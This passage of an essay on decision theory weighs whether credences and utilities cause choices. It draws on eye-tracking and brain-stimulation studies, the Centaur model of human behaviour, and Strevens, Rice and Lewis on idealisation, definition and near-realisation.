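Because different processes can lead to the same choice, psychologists also record what people do before choosing. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, hid the prizes and probabilities of gambles behind boxes on a screen. A box opened only while the participant's cursor was on it, so the researchers could record the order in which participants looked at the prizes and probabilities.

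The researchers were testing the priority heuristic, the shortcut that Moscati discusses. Someone who follows it compares two gambles one feature at a time, so they should look back and forth between the gambles. Someone who weighs each prize by its probability should look back and forth between the prize and probability within each gamble. Participants looked within gambles far more often than the heuristic can explain. This supports the idea that people consider prizes and probabilities together. It is weaker evidence that they multiply them, because someone might look from $120 to 10 per cent simply to understand the offer.

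Where people look also seems to affect what they choose. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) had hungry people rate snack foods and then choose between pairs of them while a camera tracked their gaze. The researchers explained the choices with an attentional drift-diffusion model. In a drift-diffusion model, a running total moves noisily until it reaches one of two barriers, and the person chooses the option that barrier represents. In the attentional version, the item the person isn't looking at counts for less.

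Suppose Ana rates crisps at 5 and chocolate at 6, and discounts whichever item she isn't looking at to 0.3 of its value. The total drifts towards crisps at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 while she looks at the crisps, and towards chocolate at 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 while she looks at the chocolate. If she divides her time equally, she will probably take the chocolate. If she spends more than about 58 per cent of the time looking at the crisps, the average drift favours the crisps, even though she likes them less.

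People might look longer at whatever they already mean to choose, so Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008) controlled how long each item stayed in view. Longer viewing made people more likely to choose an appealing snack and less likely to choose an unappealing one. Gaze therefore seems to amplify the value an item already has, since a simple pull towards whatever is in view would have made people choose both kinds of snack more often. This is some of the best evidence in humans that something like a utility contributes to choice. It also shows that the graph is incomplete, because attention affects which item a person chooses without changing how much they like either one.

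The drift-diffusion model assumes that Ana has a value for crisps before she compares them with anything. Vlaev, Chater, Stewart and Brown (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, question this. In one theory they discuss, decision by sampling, people store no scale of values and judge an amount by recalling a few others and counting how many are smaller. Suppose Ana sees an umbrella for £10 and recalls prices of £4, £6, £8, £12 and £15. The umbrella costs more than three of the five, so it seems fairly expensive. If she has just left an expensive shop and recalls £9, £14, £18, £20 and £25, the same umbrella costs more than only one of the five and seems cheap.

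Decision by sampling can also reproduce the curves of prospect theory. People come across small sums of money more often than large ones, so an extra £10 moves a small amount past many remembered sums but a large amount past only a few. The result looks like a value function that flattens out, though nothing in the person corresponds to it. In a related experiment, Vlaev and colleagues found that the price people would pay to avoid a given electric shock depended on the other shocks in the series and on how much money they had just received. This much variation is hard to reconcile with a stable utility for avoiding that shock.

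The theory still gives values a role in choice. Ana's count of three out of five exists for a moment and affects what she does. But on this account, she has no lasting utility that one could measure on Monday and use to explain her purchase on Friday.

### Value signals in the brain

If experimenters could directly raise a utility in the brain, they would not have to infer values from choices. Researchers have come closest to this in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, describes cells there that respond to an odour signalling a particular juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk enough of that juice to be sated. Because the odour is the same, the response seems to reflect something closer to how much the animal wants the juice.

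To measure subjective value, experimenters offer a monkey two juices in varying amounts. If the monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape and three drops of apple, it values a drop of grape three times as much as a drop of apple. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys during such choices. A low current raised the value of individual offers and shifted choices in the predicted direction. A high current disrupted both the valuing and the comparing of offers, and made choices more erratic. In a follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing the offers' values. If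 that interpretation is right, valuing and comparing are separate steps, as the graph implies.

Stimulating the ventral striatum, which lies deeper in the brain than the orbitofrontal cortex, can also change choices. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) reports stimulation at 56 sites there while two monkeys were deciding whether to accept the first object they saw. Stimulation made acceptance more likely at some sites and less likely at others. The effects were clearest for objects of medium value, which makes sense because a small influence should matter most when the decision is close.

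Experiments that inactivate parts of the brain have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, inactivated the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and saw no change in their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The inactivation did disrupt the same rats in a different task, which shows that it was effective. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that inactivating a neighbouring area in mice made the relative value of two juices change erratically. Differences in species and task may explain the conflict. Gardner and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against the claim that rats' choices depend on value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex than against the claim that they depend on value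 signals at all. As *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) points out, several other regions also carry value signals, and interfering with them affects decisions too.

Hayden and Niv (2021) make a more general objection in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They argue that an animal can learn to choose well without computing values, by becoming more inclined to repeat an act after a good result and less inclined after a bad one. If Ana gets soaked on a grey morning, she becomes more inclined to take an umbrella on grey mornings, without needing a number for how bad the soaking was. A researcher would still find activity in her brain that correlates with value, because inclinations, attention and excitement all correlate with it.

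Their argument is strong against studies that only record brain activity but weaker against stimulation studies, although a current that made the monkey more inclined to take the grape juice would look much the same as one that raised the juice's value. The weakened response after drinking is harder for them to explain, since a habit should persist until the animal tries the juice again and finds it disappointing. They could reply that thirst is one of the cues that trigger the habit. To decide between the two accounts, an experimenter would need to raise a value and see whether the change affected choices in situations the animal had never encountered.

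In humans the evidence is mostly correlational. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, questions whether the brain has a common currency of value, but it describes scans in which overlapping regions respond to money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. Activity in one part tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face. Injuries provide some causal evidence, though an injury can impair memory, emotion and attention together. According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, another 2023 review, researchers have long linked indecisiveness and poor judgement to damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal region.

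Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who co-wrote both stimulation studies, told WashU Medicine that the circuit probably also serves human decisions about careers and marriage. That is a large extrapolation from monkeys choosing between juices. The monkeys knew the drinks and could see the amounts on offer, so they faced almost no uncertainty, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether the brain weighs values by credences.

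### Centaur and its critics

The most accurate general predictor of behaviour in psychological experiments is Centaur, a language model that predicts people's responses without specifying their values or credences. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, created it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments, in which over 60,000 participants made more than ten million choices. Given a transcript of an experiment so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each response the participant might make next.

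Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of its training. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to what people did. Centaur scored 0.44, while the specialised cognitive models, which included a version of prospect theory, averaged 0.56. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the response a person made, and the other models about 57 per cent. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment and also predicted behaviour in some tasks that were absent from its training. Its internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people doing a learning task better than the original Llama's did, though neither model was trained on brain data.

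Critics accept most of these results but deny that they show how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict such results as easily as real data, so its success with real data is little evidence of how memory works. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves erratically when experimenters give it absurd instructions.

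Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks in which Centaur had best predicted people's choices and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, this was true even when Centaur's only input was the sequence of keys that the participant had pressed. Some of its accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Similarly, someone could predict fairly well whether Ana will take her umbrella today from whether she took it yesterday, without knowing anything about the weather or what she thinks of it.

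*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that another Meta model, Llama Maverick, scored so close to Centaur that the difference was not statistically significant. If different systems can predict people equally well, a good score cannot show that any of them works the way people do. The paper concludes that predicting behaviour well is evidence of competence at the task, and that similar behaviour does not imply similar computations.

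Predictive models may still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that people count positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Among the choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, the researchers found cases in which people chose the product favored by a more reliable expert, even though the other had more positive ratings. They replaced the strict rule with an average of the two heuristics, and the new model fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

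They concluded that people combine heuristics instead of adding up weighted ratings, but in their equations a combination of heuristics can also be a weighted sum. Counting gives the four ratings weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and following the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Averaging the two scores equally gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. A person who used neither heuristic but trusted the experts to those degrees would make the same choices.

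Another approach uses machine learning for only part of a model. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) describes a search in which researchers chose a model's components on psychological grounds and used neural networks to learn the functions inside them. Later experiments could at least test what such a model implies about inner states.

### Which arrows have support

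The evidence for the causal graph is uneven:

| Part of the graph | Support | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities affect the ranking | Stimulation in monkeys; longer viewing has opposite effects on liked and disliked snacks | Other options, wording and gaze also affect the ranking; values may not be stable |
| Credences affect the ranking | Choices respond to stated probabilities; people look back and forth between a prize and its probability | Allais choices don't fit plain weighting by probability |
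| The ranking causes the act | Weak stimulation in monkeys disrupts comparison but not values | Animals may learn inclinations to act without ranking anything |
| Evidence affects choice only through credences | Little | People prefer some sources of uncertainty to others of matching probability |
| Utilities don't affect credences | None from these experiments | Stated probabilities leave little room for wishful thinking |

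The evidence that credences cause choices is weaker than it looks. When an experimenter changes a probability on the screen, she changes the participant's evidence. The participant's choice may then change because a credence changed, or because the new number triggered a rule, as the cloud on Ana's phone might. In these experiments, no one changed a person's credence while keeping the evidence fixed, or directly raised one of a person's utilities and then checked that credences stayed the same.

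An experimenter could partly test whether credences cause choices without having access to the brain. The experimenter could lead people to the same reported credence by different routes, such as a forecast, a look at the sky or a friend's advice, and see whether they then choose alike. If the evidence affects choice only through credence, the route should make no difference. People's preference for betting on familiar subjects suggests that the route sometimes matters, at least when they are gambling for money.

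## When a theory may leave causes out

Experiments have found many influences on choice that expected utility theory omits, such as where people look, the wording of a problem and the other options on offer. A defender of the theory can accept these findings and reply that decision theory might be an idealisation, which includes the main causes of choice (credences and utilities) and deliberately leaves out the minor ones. Similarly, an astronomer can treat the Earth as a single point when calculating its orbit, because its mountains and oceans hardly affect its path. Whether this defence works depends on which causes a theory may leave out.

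### Strevens's test

Strevens has proposed a rule for what an explanation may leave out. On his account, an explanation of an event is a causal model, a set of true statements that entail the event, where each step of the deduction matches an actual causal step. The statements describe the starting conditions, the laws that connect them to the event and the absence of anything that would interfere. To test whether a detail matters, a theorist removes it and checks whether the remaining statements still entail the event. If they do, the detail made no difference, and the explanation is better without it.

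Brian Weatherson illustrates the rule in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* with Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. Sam bought the eggs at midday but would have been just as sick after buying them at ten, so the explanation can leave out the time. It shouldn't become as vague as "Sam ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka", though that would also entail the vomiting. Strevens rules out the vaguer version by requiring explanations to be cohesive. The causal processes that fit a cohesive explanation must form a continuous range, each only slightly different from the next, and there is nothing in between eating eggs and drinking vodka.

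An idealisation goes further than an omission, because it puts something false in the model. Strevens's example is Boyle's law, which states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays roughly constant if the temperature and the amount of gas don't change. In the standard explanation, gas molecules hit the walls of their container but never one another. Real molecules hit one another all the time, but these collisions have almost no effect on how hard and how often molecules hit the walls. For Strevens, the false assumption indicates that the collisions make no difference.

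In *Idealisations in Economics*, Weatherson (2004) draws on Strevens to argue that scientists often want to explain only roughly where a value falls. If a factor affects the exact value but not the rough one, a theory that aims at the rough value is better without it. The number of collisions in a gas is enormous, but whether ignoring them is a large distortion depends on what the model is for. A model of how fast gas spreads from an open container has to include the collisions, because they slow it down a great deal.

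### The bag by the door

Suppose that Ana's work bag stands by her door, and that picking it up inclines her to walk out without the umbrella. The effect is as strong as adding 0.5 to the expected utility of leaving the umbrella, though the bag changes neither her credence in rain nor how much she minds getting wet. Expected utility theory leaves the bag out. The table shows how far carrying beats leaving, with and without it:

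| Credence in rain | Margin without the bag | Margin with the bag | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | Leaves the umbrella either way |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Leaves it because of the bag |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | Takes it either way |

When Ana's credence is 0.8, a theorist can replace "the bag added 0.5 to leaving" with the weaker statement "nothing else added as much as 4.4 to leaving", and the model still entails that she takes the umbrella. The theorist can leave the bag out because it made no difference to her choice. When her credence is 0.3, the corresponding statement is "nothing else added as much as 0.4 to leaving", which is false because the bag added 0.5. Any explanation of why she left the umbrella that morning must therefore include the bag.

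In general, the margin is 8*p* − 2 without the bag and 8*p* − 2.5 with it, where *p* is her credence. The bag therefore raises the credence at which she starts taking the umbrella from 0.25 to 0.3125, and changes her choice only when her credence is between those numbers. If her credences over a year are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that happens on about one morning in sixteen. She takes the umbrella on 69 per cent of mornings, and the theory predicts 75 per cent. That is close enough to estimate roughly how often she carries it, but not to explain her choice every morning.

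Even on a single morning, the omission can be harmless for one purpose and not for another. Suppose that Ana's credence is 0.8 but the umbrella is upstairs, and that fetching it would reduce her utility by 4 units. She would fetch it without the bag, when the margin is 4.4, but not with the bag, when the margin is 3.9.

Weatherson's example of petrol stations shows how to read the theory's false claim that nothing else affects the choice. Four stations on one corner charge the same price, because any station that charged more would lose its customers. This explanation assumes that buyers learn the prices at no cost, maximise utility and regard one station's petrol as a perfect substitute for another's. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Weatherson agrees with Strevens that we should read them loosely, as we read "Brazil is triangular". "No cost" means a cost in some range that includes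 zero, and the range depends on what the economist is explaining. The range has to be narrow if she is explaining why stations put up such big price signs, since the signs exist to reduce the cost of learning prices. On this reading, "nothing else affects Ana's choice" means that the other influences add up to less than the margin.

Success in one case is therefore a poor guide to the next. Milton Friedman thought that the success of utility-maximising models in some areas of economics was evidence for using them in others, such as the study of discrimination in hiring. Weatherson rejects this inference because an omission that is harmless in one area can be a serious distortion in another. Bob McGrew, commenting on the essay, replied that an idealisation can carry over if the reason it worked in the first area also holds in the second. Ana's case suggests that such a reason might be that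 the margins are wide and the other influences weak. A theorist who knows this can expect the theory to work, but she needs evidence from outside the theory that the other influences are weak.

Strevens's test also requires the statements that remain in the model to be true, so although it can justify leaving out the bag, it can't justify including a credence that had no effect. If Ana just follows the cloud picture on her phone, the statement "her credence in rain led her to take the umbrella" is false, however well it predicts what she does. The idealisation defence therefore assumes that credences and utilities cause choices, and gives no independent reason to believe that they do.

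### Departures that don't cancel out

Theorists sometimes add that people's errors cancel out on average. Suppose that on half of all mornings the bag pushes Ana towards leaving the umbrella by 0.5, and on the other half a neighbour's reminder pushes her equally towards taking it. She then takes it once her credence reaches 0.3125 on bag mornings and 0.1875 on reminder mornings, and over the year she still takes it on 75 per cent of mornings, as the theory predicts. But if the bag is there every day, averaging over more mornings won't bring the figure back to 75 per cent.

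In *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) object to the cancelling argument because psychologists have found many biases that push people in the same direction. In the Allais choices, for example, many people give special weight to certainty. If a theorist removes this sensitivity from the model, the model no longer entails what people choose. By Strevens's test, the sensitivity is therefore a difference-maker, and a theory of those choices may not leave it out.

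Leaving out probability distortion may still be harmless elsewhere. Allowing for it barely improved predictions for Peterson and colleagues' large collection of gambles. For most of those gambles, either the distortion was too weak to change which option ranked higher, or a suitable utility curve could make up for it. The idealisation defence is therefore reasonable for many everyday gambles but fails for those near certainty. A defender could make the weaker claim that people respond in some way to how likely and how good the outcomes are, but several rival theories imply that too.

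### Rice's objection

Strevens's account requires the true part of a model to be separable from the false part. Rice (2018) argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that many successful models cannot be separated this way, because their false assumptions misdescribe the difference-makers themselves.

One of Rice's examples is a model of eiders, ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic. Eiders often dive most at the start and end of their feeding period, when the currents are strong and diving is least profitable. To explain this, biologists divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step, a duck could rest on the water, dive or climb onto the ice. The biologists calculated which series of decisions would gain the most energy over the whole cycle, allowing for the time and energy that digestion takes. The result matched the ducks' behaviour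 better than models that considered only the available time or only the profitability of each dive. The intended explanation is that natural selection favoured this pattern. But Rice points out that such models typically assume an infinitely large population, offspring exactly like their parents and selection pressures that never change. No real process of selection meets these conditions, and biologists can't simply remove the assumptions, because the mathematics depends on them.

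Expected utility theory also makes false assumptions that its mathematics requires. Savage's derivation of credences, for example, assumes that a person has preferences even about acts that no one could perform. No one has that many preferences, so the proof that would give Ana a credence of exactly 0.3 relies on a false assumption about her.

Strevens's loose reading answers part of this objection. An infinite population can stand for one so large that chance hardly matters, and a credence of exactly 0.3 can stand for one near it. The reading works less well for another of Rice's examples, the physics of abrupt changes such as boiling. The equations produce a truly abrupt change only if the number of particles is infinite, so "infinite" can't just mean "very large" unless the physicist needs to explain only a very steep change. Decision theory seems closer to the population case, because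 making a credence slightly vague usually doesn't change which act the theory ranks highest. But the value people give to a prize also seems to depend on what else is on offer, and reading the numbers loosely doesn't correct for that.

The causes of a choice may also have no separate contributions to sort into major and minor. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* identifies a common assumption that the real system divides into parts whose contributions can be told apart. Ana's bag fit this assumption because it always added 0.5. Suppose instead that fumbling with the bag distracts her from the weather, so that she gives rain only half the weight her credence warrants. The margin becomes 4*p* − 2. The bag now takes 1.2 off the margin when her credence is 0.3 and 3.2 when it is 0.8, so its effect depends on the credence whose effect the theorist is trying to isolate. She now takes the umbrella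 only if her credence is above 0.5. A theorist could describe this precisely, but not as the theory's prediction plus a small disturbance.

### Markets and crowds

Rice himself justifies such models by appealing to universality, the fact that very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. For example, the sum of many small, independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what the influences are. Rice thinks that studying a false model can explain a real system's large-scale behaviour if both belong to a class of systems that share that behaviour. The model need not describe the real causes correctly, but someone has to show that both belong to the class.

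Some markets seem to meet this condition. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that standard results about demand hold even if buyers choose at random from what they can afford. Suppose shoppers with £12 each buy a random amount of tea. At £1 a packet they can buy anything from 0 to 12 packets, and average 6. At £2 they can buy at most 6, and average 3. Demand falls as the price rises, even though no shopper is maximising anything. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder later ran computerised markets in which programs made random bids and offers, and the markets still distributed the goods efficiently. In both cases, budgets explain the result. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski discuss similar cases as examples of robustness, meaning that a model's result still holds when the modeller replaces one of its assumptions.

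Crowds don't always behave this way. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski cite work by George Akerlof and Janet Yellen on models in which people lose almost nothing by being slightly irrational, yet greatly change the outcome for the whole economy. A defender of a market model therefore has to show that the result of that particular model doesn't depend on its false assumptions about individuals.

Even when the result is robust, individuals may reach it in very different ways. Weatherson describes auctions of rights to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico. Firms that already drilled next door made large profits on average, while other firms roughly broke even. Economists explained this with a simple game. One bidder knows what the site is worth, a value *x* between 0 and 1, and the other knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy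 alone, the informed bidder offers *x*/2 and the other offers a random amount between 0 and 0.5. If the site is worth 0.6, the informed bidder offers 0.3 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning and gaining 0.3, so its average profit is 0.18. An uninformed bidder who offers 0.3 wins only when the site is worth less than 0.6. Such sites are worth 0.3 on average, so the bidder breaks even.

Real firms might follow these strategies because their managers reason well, because they fear that rivals will discover their plans, or because firms that bid differently went out of business. These causes have little in common physically, so Strevens's cohesion requirement seems to rule out an explanation that economists consider good. Weatherson concludes that an explanation only needs to be cohesive by the standards of the science that uses it.

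If he is right, expected utility theory can explain what happens in a market whose members decide in many different ways. But its success is then poor evidence that any of them has credences and utilities, since the shoppers who choose at random need neither. A single person's choice is also less likely to meet Rice's condition, because there are no other people's choices to average out its peculiarities. In Ana's case, one bag reverses the result when her credence is 0.3.

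### Explaining and setting a standard

Decision theorists also use idealisations to work out what people ought to do. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, begins with agents who think perfectly and know exactly what each option would lead to. In that model, a rational choice maximises utility. Weirich then removes the assumption of full information, so that agents have to maximise expected utility instead. With full information, expected utility is the same as utility, so the new model includes the old one as a special case. He compares this to the step from Boyle's law, which holds a gas's temperature fixed, to a more general law that lets temperature vary:

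*P*₁*V*₁ = *P*₂*V*₂ becomes *P*₁*V*₁/*T*₁ = *P*₂*V*₂/*T*₂

Next, Weirich drops the assumption that agents can consider any number of things without effort. In the simple model, an option's utility covers everything in the world that would result, including the past. Weirich argues that agents can ignore whatever would be the same whichever option they chose. If the rest of Ana's world is worth 100 to her, carrying scores 107.4 and leaving scores 107, so the margin is still 0.4.

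Idealisations like these remove the excuses real people have for failing to maximise utility. Real people may be blameless because they couldn't identify the best option or because the decision didn't deserve the effort. Ana, for example, might lose 0.5 in time and trouble by doing the calculation, which is more than the 0.4 she would lose by making the wrong choice. Weirich holds that experiments can't answer whether an ideal agent should maximise utility. A normative model can therefore be entirely correct even if credences and utilities never cause anyone's choices, so the theory's merits as a standard can't support it as an account of causes.

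Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, thinks the theory's purpose is to help explain how real people behave, not to give advice. It does this by describing how an idealised decider decides. In a talk with the same title, Weatherson (2024) describes this decider as having our information and preferences but not our computational limits. People shouldn't try to imitate it, because much of what it does makes sense only for someone without those limits. On his view, decision theory is useful when the differences between the ideal decider and us are small enough to ignore in an explanation.

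### From a good explanation to a definition

Suppose that Ana's credences and utilities cause her choices, and that the theory explains most of those choices well. The theory still might not be accurate enough to define her credences and utilities, because a definition needs details that a good explanation leaves out. When Ana takes her umbrella with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain, the exact number is redundant by Strevens's test. Even with the original bag by the door, she would have taken the umbrella at any credence above 0.3125, so the best explanation mentions only that range. But a definition of a credence of 0.8 has to distinguish it from a credence of 0.5. The explanation can also leave out the dark clouds that made her expect rain, because her credence and utilities entail the act without them. A definition of belief can't leave out evidence so easily, since responding to evidence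 is part of what beliefs do.

Whether an idealisation is good enough also depends on what the theorist is explaining, but whether someone has a belief doesn't seem to. A theory that leaves out the bag explains why Ana takes her umbrella when her credence is 0.8, but not why she leaves it when her credence is 0.3. It would be absurd to conclude that she has a credence on the first morning and none on the second.

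A functionalist can reply that a definition describes what a state typically does. Lewis's defective calculator still has a number in its register even when the number lacks its usual effects, and Ana may likewise still have her credence when the bag occasionally prevents its usual effect. This reply works well for occasional disturbances, but not for the Allais pattern if most people give special weight to certainty, because their states then typically play a different role from the one in the theory. A functionalist who wants to call those states credences and utilities has to say how large a difference the definition allows.

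## How near a realisation must be

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) proposed a rule for how much error a definition can tolerate. The rule is part of a general method for defining several new terms at once. The earlier sentence about states *x* and *y* that lead a person to pick up an umbrella was a simple example of that method.

### From a theory to a definition

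Suppose someone proposes a theory that contains unfamiliar terms, such as "credence" and "utility", along with words that everyone already understands. Lewis calls the unfamiliar ones T-terms and the others O-terms. The O-terms needn't refer to anything observable. They can come from mathematics, or include words like "because". The theorist writes the whole theory as one long sentence. If **t** stands for the list of T-terms, the sentence is:

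T[**t**]

Replacing each T-term with a variable gives T[**x**], which contains only familiar words. Any list of things that makes T[**x**] true is a realisation of the theory. The claim that there is at least one realisation is the theory's Ramsey sentence:

∃**x** T[**x**]

The symbol ∃ means "there exist". The Ramsey sentence implies everything that the original theory implies in the old vocabulary, but it doesn't settle what the T-terms name. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested settling that with the conditional that if the theory has a realisation, the T-terms name one.

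∃**x** T[**x**] → T[**t**]

Lewis thinks this is too permissive, because a theorist who gives something a name implies that there is exactly one thing to name. He therefore requires the realisation to be unique, and arrives at this definition:

**t** = ι**x** T[**x**]

Here ι**x** means "the **x** such that". If the theory has no realisation, its terms have a meaning but don't name anything, like "the moon of Venus", since Venus has no moon. The same is true if the theory has several realisations. Its terms are then like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

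Under this method, if neuroscientists found that certain brain states uniquely realise the theory, it would follow from the definition that those states are the person's credences and utilities. Lewis knew that nobody had ever introduced everyday psychology as a new theory, but he hypothesised that mental words mean what they would have meant if somebody had.

He illustrates the method with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. According to the detective, X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y went to the attic and set a time bomb. Seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and when the bomb went off X fired three shots into the study. The guests have never heard these names, and learn what they mean from the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock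 and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

### The wrong time

Now suppose the detective made one small mistake, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37. His story is then true of nobody, so by the strict definition the three names refer to nobody. Lewis avoids this result by relaxing the definition. Plum, Peacock and Mustard realise the corrected story, so they are a near-realisation of the original. Under his rule, the terms name the members of the nearest realisation, provided that one realisation is nearer than all the others and is near enough. Otherwise they name nothing. He expected the rule to matter in science, where theories are often nearly realised but rarely realised exactly.

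Lewis describes near-realisation as "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". It is easy to understand in his example because the rest of the story still points to the same three people. It gets harder if we try to count the detective's mistakes. Here are two ways of writing down what he said about the times:

| | Attic | Billiard room |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Y went there at 11:17 | X met Z seventeen minutes after Y went to the attic |
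| Version 2 | Y went there at 11:17 | X met Z at 11:34 |

The two versions are logically equivalent. If Y really went to the attic at 11:37 and the meeting was at 11:54, version 1 contains one mistake and version 2 contains two. If the meeting was at 11:34 instead, the counts are reversed. The number of mistakes therefore depends on how the theorist divides the story into statements.

Some mistakes also matter more than others. Suppose Plum was Body's partner in Uganda and handed over the lead pipe, but Scarlet fired the shots. Plum fits more of what the detective said about X, but guests who mainly want to know who shot at Mr Body may reasonably conclude that X is Scarlet.

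### Counting clauses and weighting them

Decision theory raises the same problems. Suppose a theory of persons has ten clauses. One is the choice rule, that people perform the act with the highest expected utility. The other nine describe how evidence changes credences, how credences affect what surprises people, what people say when asked, and so on.

Suppose also that we have two candidate interpretations of Ana. Interpretation A identifies her credence in rain with a state that rises when she sees dark clouds and leaves her surprised if the afternoon is dry. It satisfies every clause except the choice rule, which it fails because she often leaves her umbrella at home when that state is high. Interpretation B assigns whatever credences and utilities make sense of her choices. It satisfies seven clauses, including the choice rule.

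If every clause counts equally, A wins by 9 to 7. If the choice rule has a weight of *w* and every other clause has a weight of 1, A still scores 9 and B scores 6 + *w*:

| Weight of the choice rule | A | B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | B |

At a weight of 3, Lewis's rule implies that "credence" names nothing in Ana, because the two interpretations are equally near. A theorist can't avoid the problem by refusing to use weights. If she divides the choice rule into four clauses, for clothing, food, money and work, B wins by 10 to 9 on an unweighted count.

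Lewis also suggested building tolerance for error into the theory itself, by collecting everyone's platitudes about the mind and requiring only that most of them be true. A looser theory is easier to realise but harder to realise uniquely, and the strict definition requires a unique realisation. If "most" of Ana's ten clauses means at least six, A and B both realise the looser theory perfectly, so the terms again name nothing. If "most" means at least eight, only A realises it.

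Lewis also considered making some platitudes compulsory. Suppose it is compulsory that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. Then a man who is not in pain, but has the state that usually plays the role of that belief, would have no mental states at all rather than a mistaken belief, because on Lewis's method either all mental terms refer or none do. Lewis neither accepted nor rejected this supposition. If the choice rule were compulsory in the same way, interpretation A would fail even if it got everything else right, and anyone who made the Allais choices might have no beliefs, desires or pains. That is a good reason to give the choice rule limited weight.

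### Why Lewis gave no measure

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, acknowledges that Lewis never said precisely what makes a candidate good enough, or how to choose between imperfect ones. Elliott thinks Lewis would have considered it pointless to try, partly because he expected everyday psychology to be fairly accurate about most actual people. The choice between imperfect candidates would then matter only in rare or imaginary cases. Lewis also thought that everyday psychology was imprecise, so there might be no precise answer.

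Whether everyday psychology is accurate depends on how much rationality it attributes to people. According to Elliott, Lewis thought it attributed only a modest amount. Lewis wrote in a 1968 letter that people cut corners because the ideal theory requires enormous amounts of memory and calculation, and he later wrote that everyday psychology attributes to people "a modicum of rationality". On this view, someone who makes the Allais choices may still conform to everyday psychology, because it doesn't imply that people maximise expected utility exactly. But we would still need to know how much rationality a modicum is. More than half of Tversky and Kahneman's money managers made an inconsistent pair of choices, yet they presumably chose sensibly most of the time.

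An interpretation that makes a person look more rational is not necessarily a nearer realisation. If Ana forgets her umbrella, an interpreter could make her seem more rational by supposing that she secretly wanted to get wet. But everyday psychology leads us to expect some forgetfulness, so the better interpretation is that she forgot. Elliott reports that several of Lewis's critics, including Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, rely on reading Lewis as measuring nearness by how rational an interpretation makes the person look. Elliott replies that Lewis warned against making people out to be too rational.

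The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi models Lewis's method as a vote. One voter ranks interpretations by how well the person's beliefs fit the evidence, another by how well the beliefs and desires make sense of behaviour, and a third by how natural their contents are. The method selects the interpretation that best balances the three rankings. Elliott objects that evidence and behaviour can't be judged separately, because part of what makes something a belief or desire is what the person would do given different evidence. For example, a man who never meets a clown may still fear clowns, because he would run away if he met one.

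Suppose Ana has seen only clear skies for a month and has left her umbrella at home every day. One interpretation gives her a strong dislike of getting soaked, and another gives her none. Both give her a low credence in rain, which fits her evidence, and both make sense of her leaving the umbrella. They differ on what she would have done under dark clouds, which none of the three voters considers. So a measure of nearness has to cover choices she would make on evidence she never receives.

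### Typical people and odd ones

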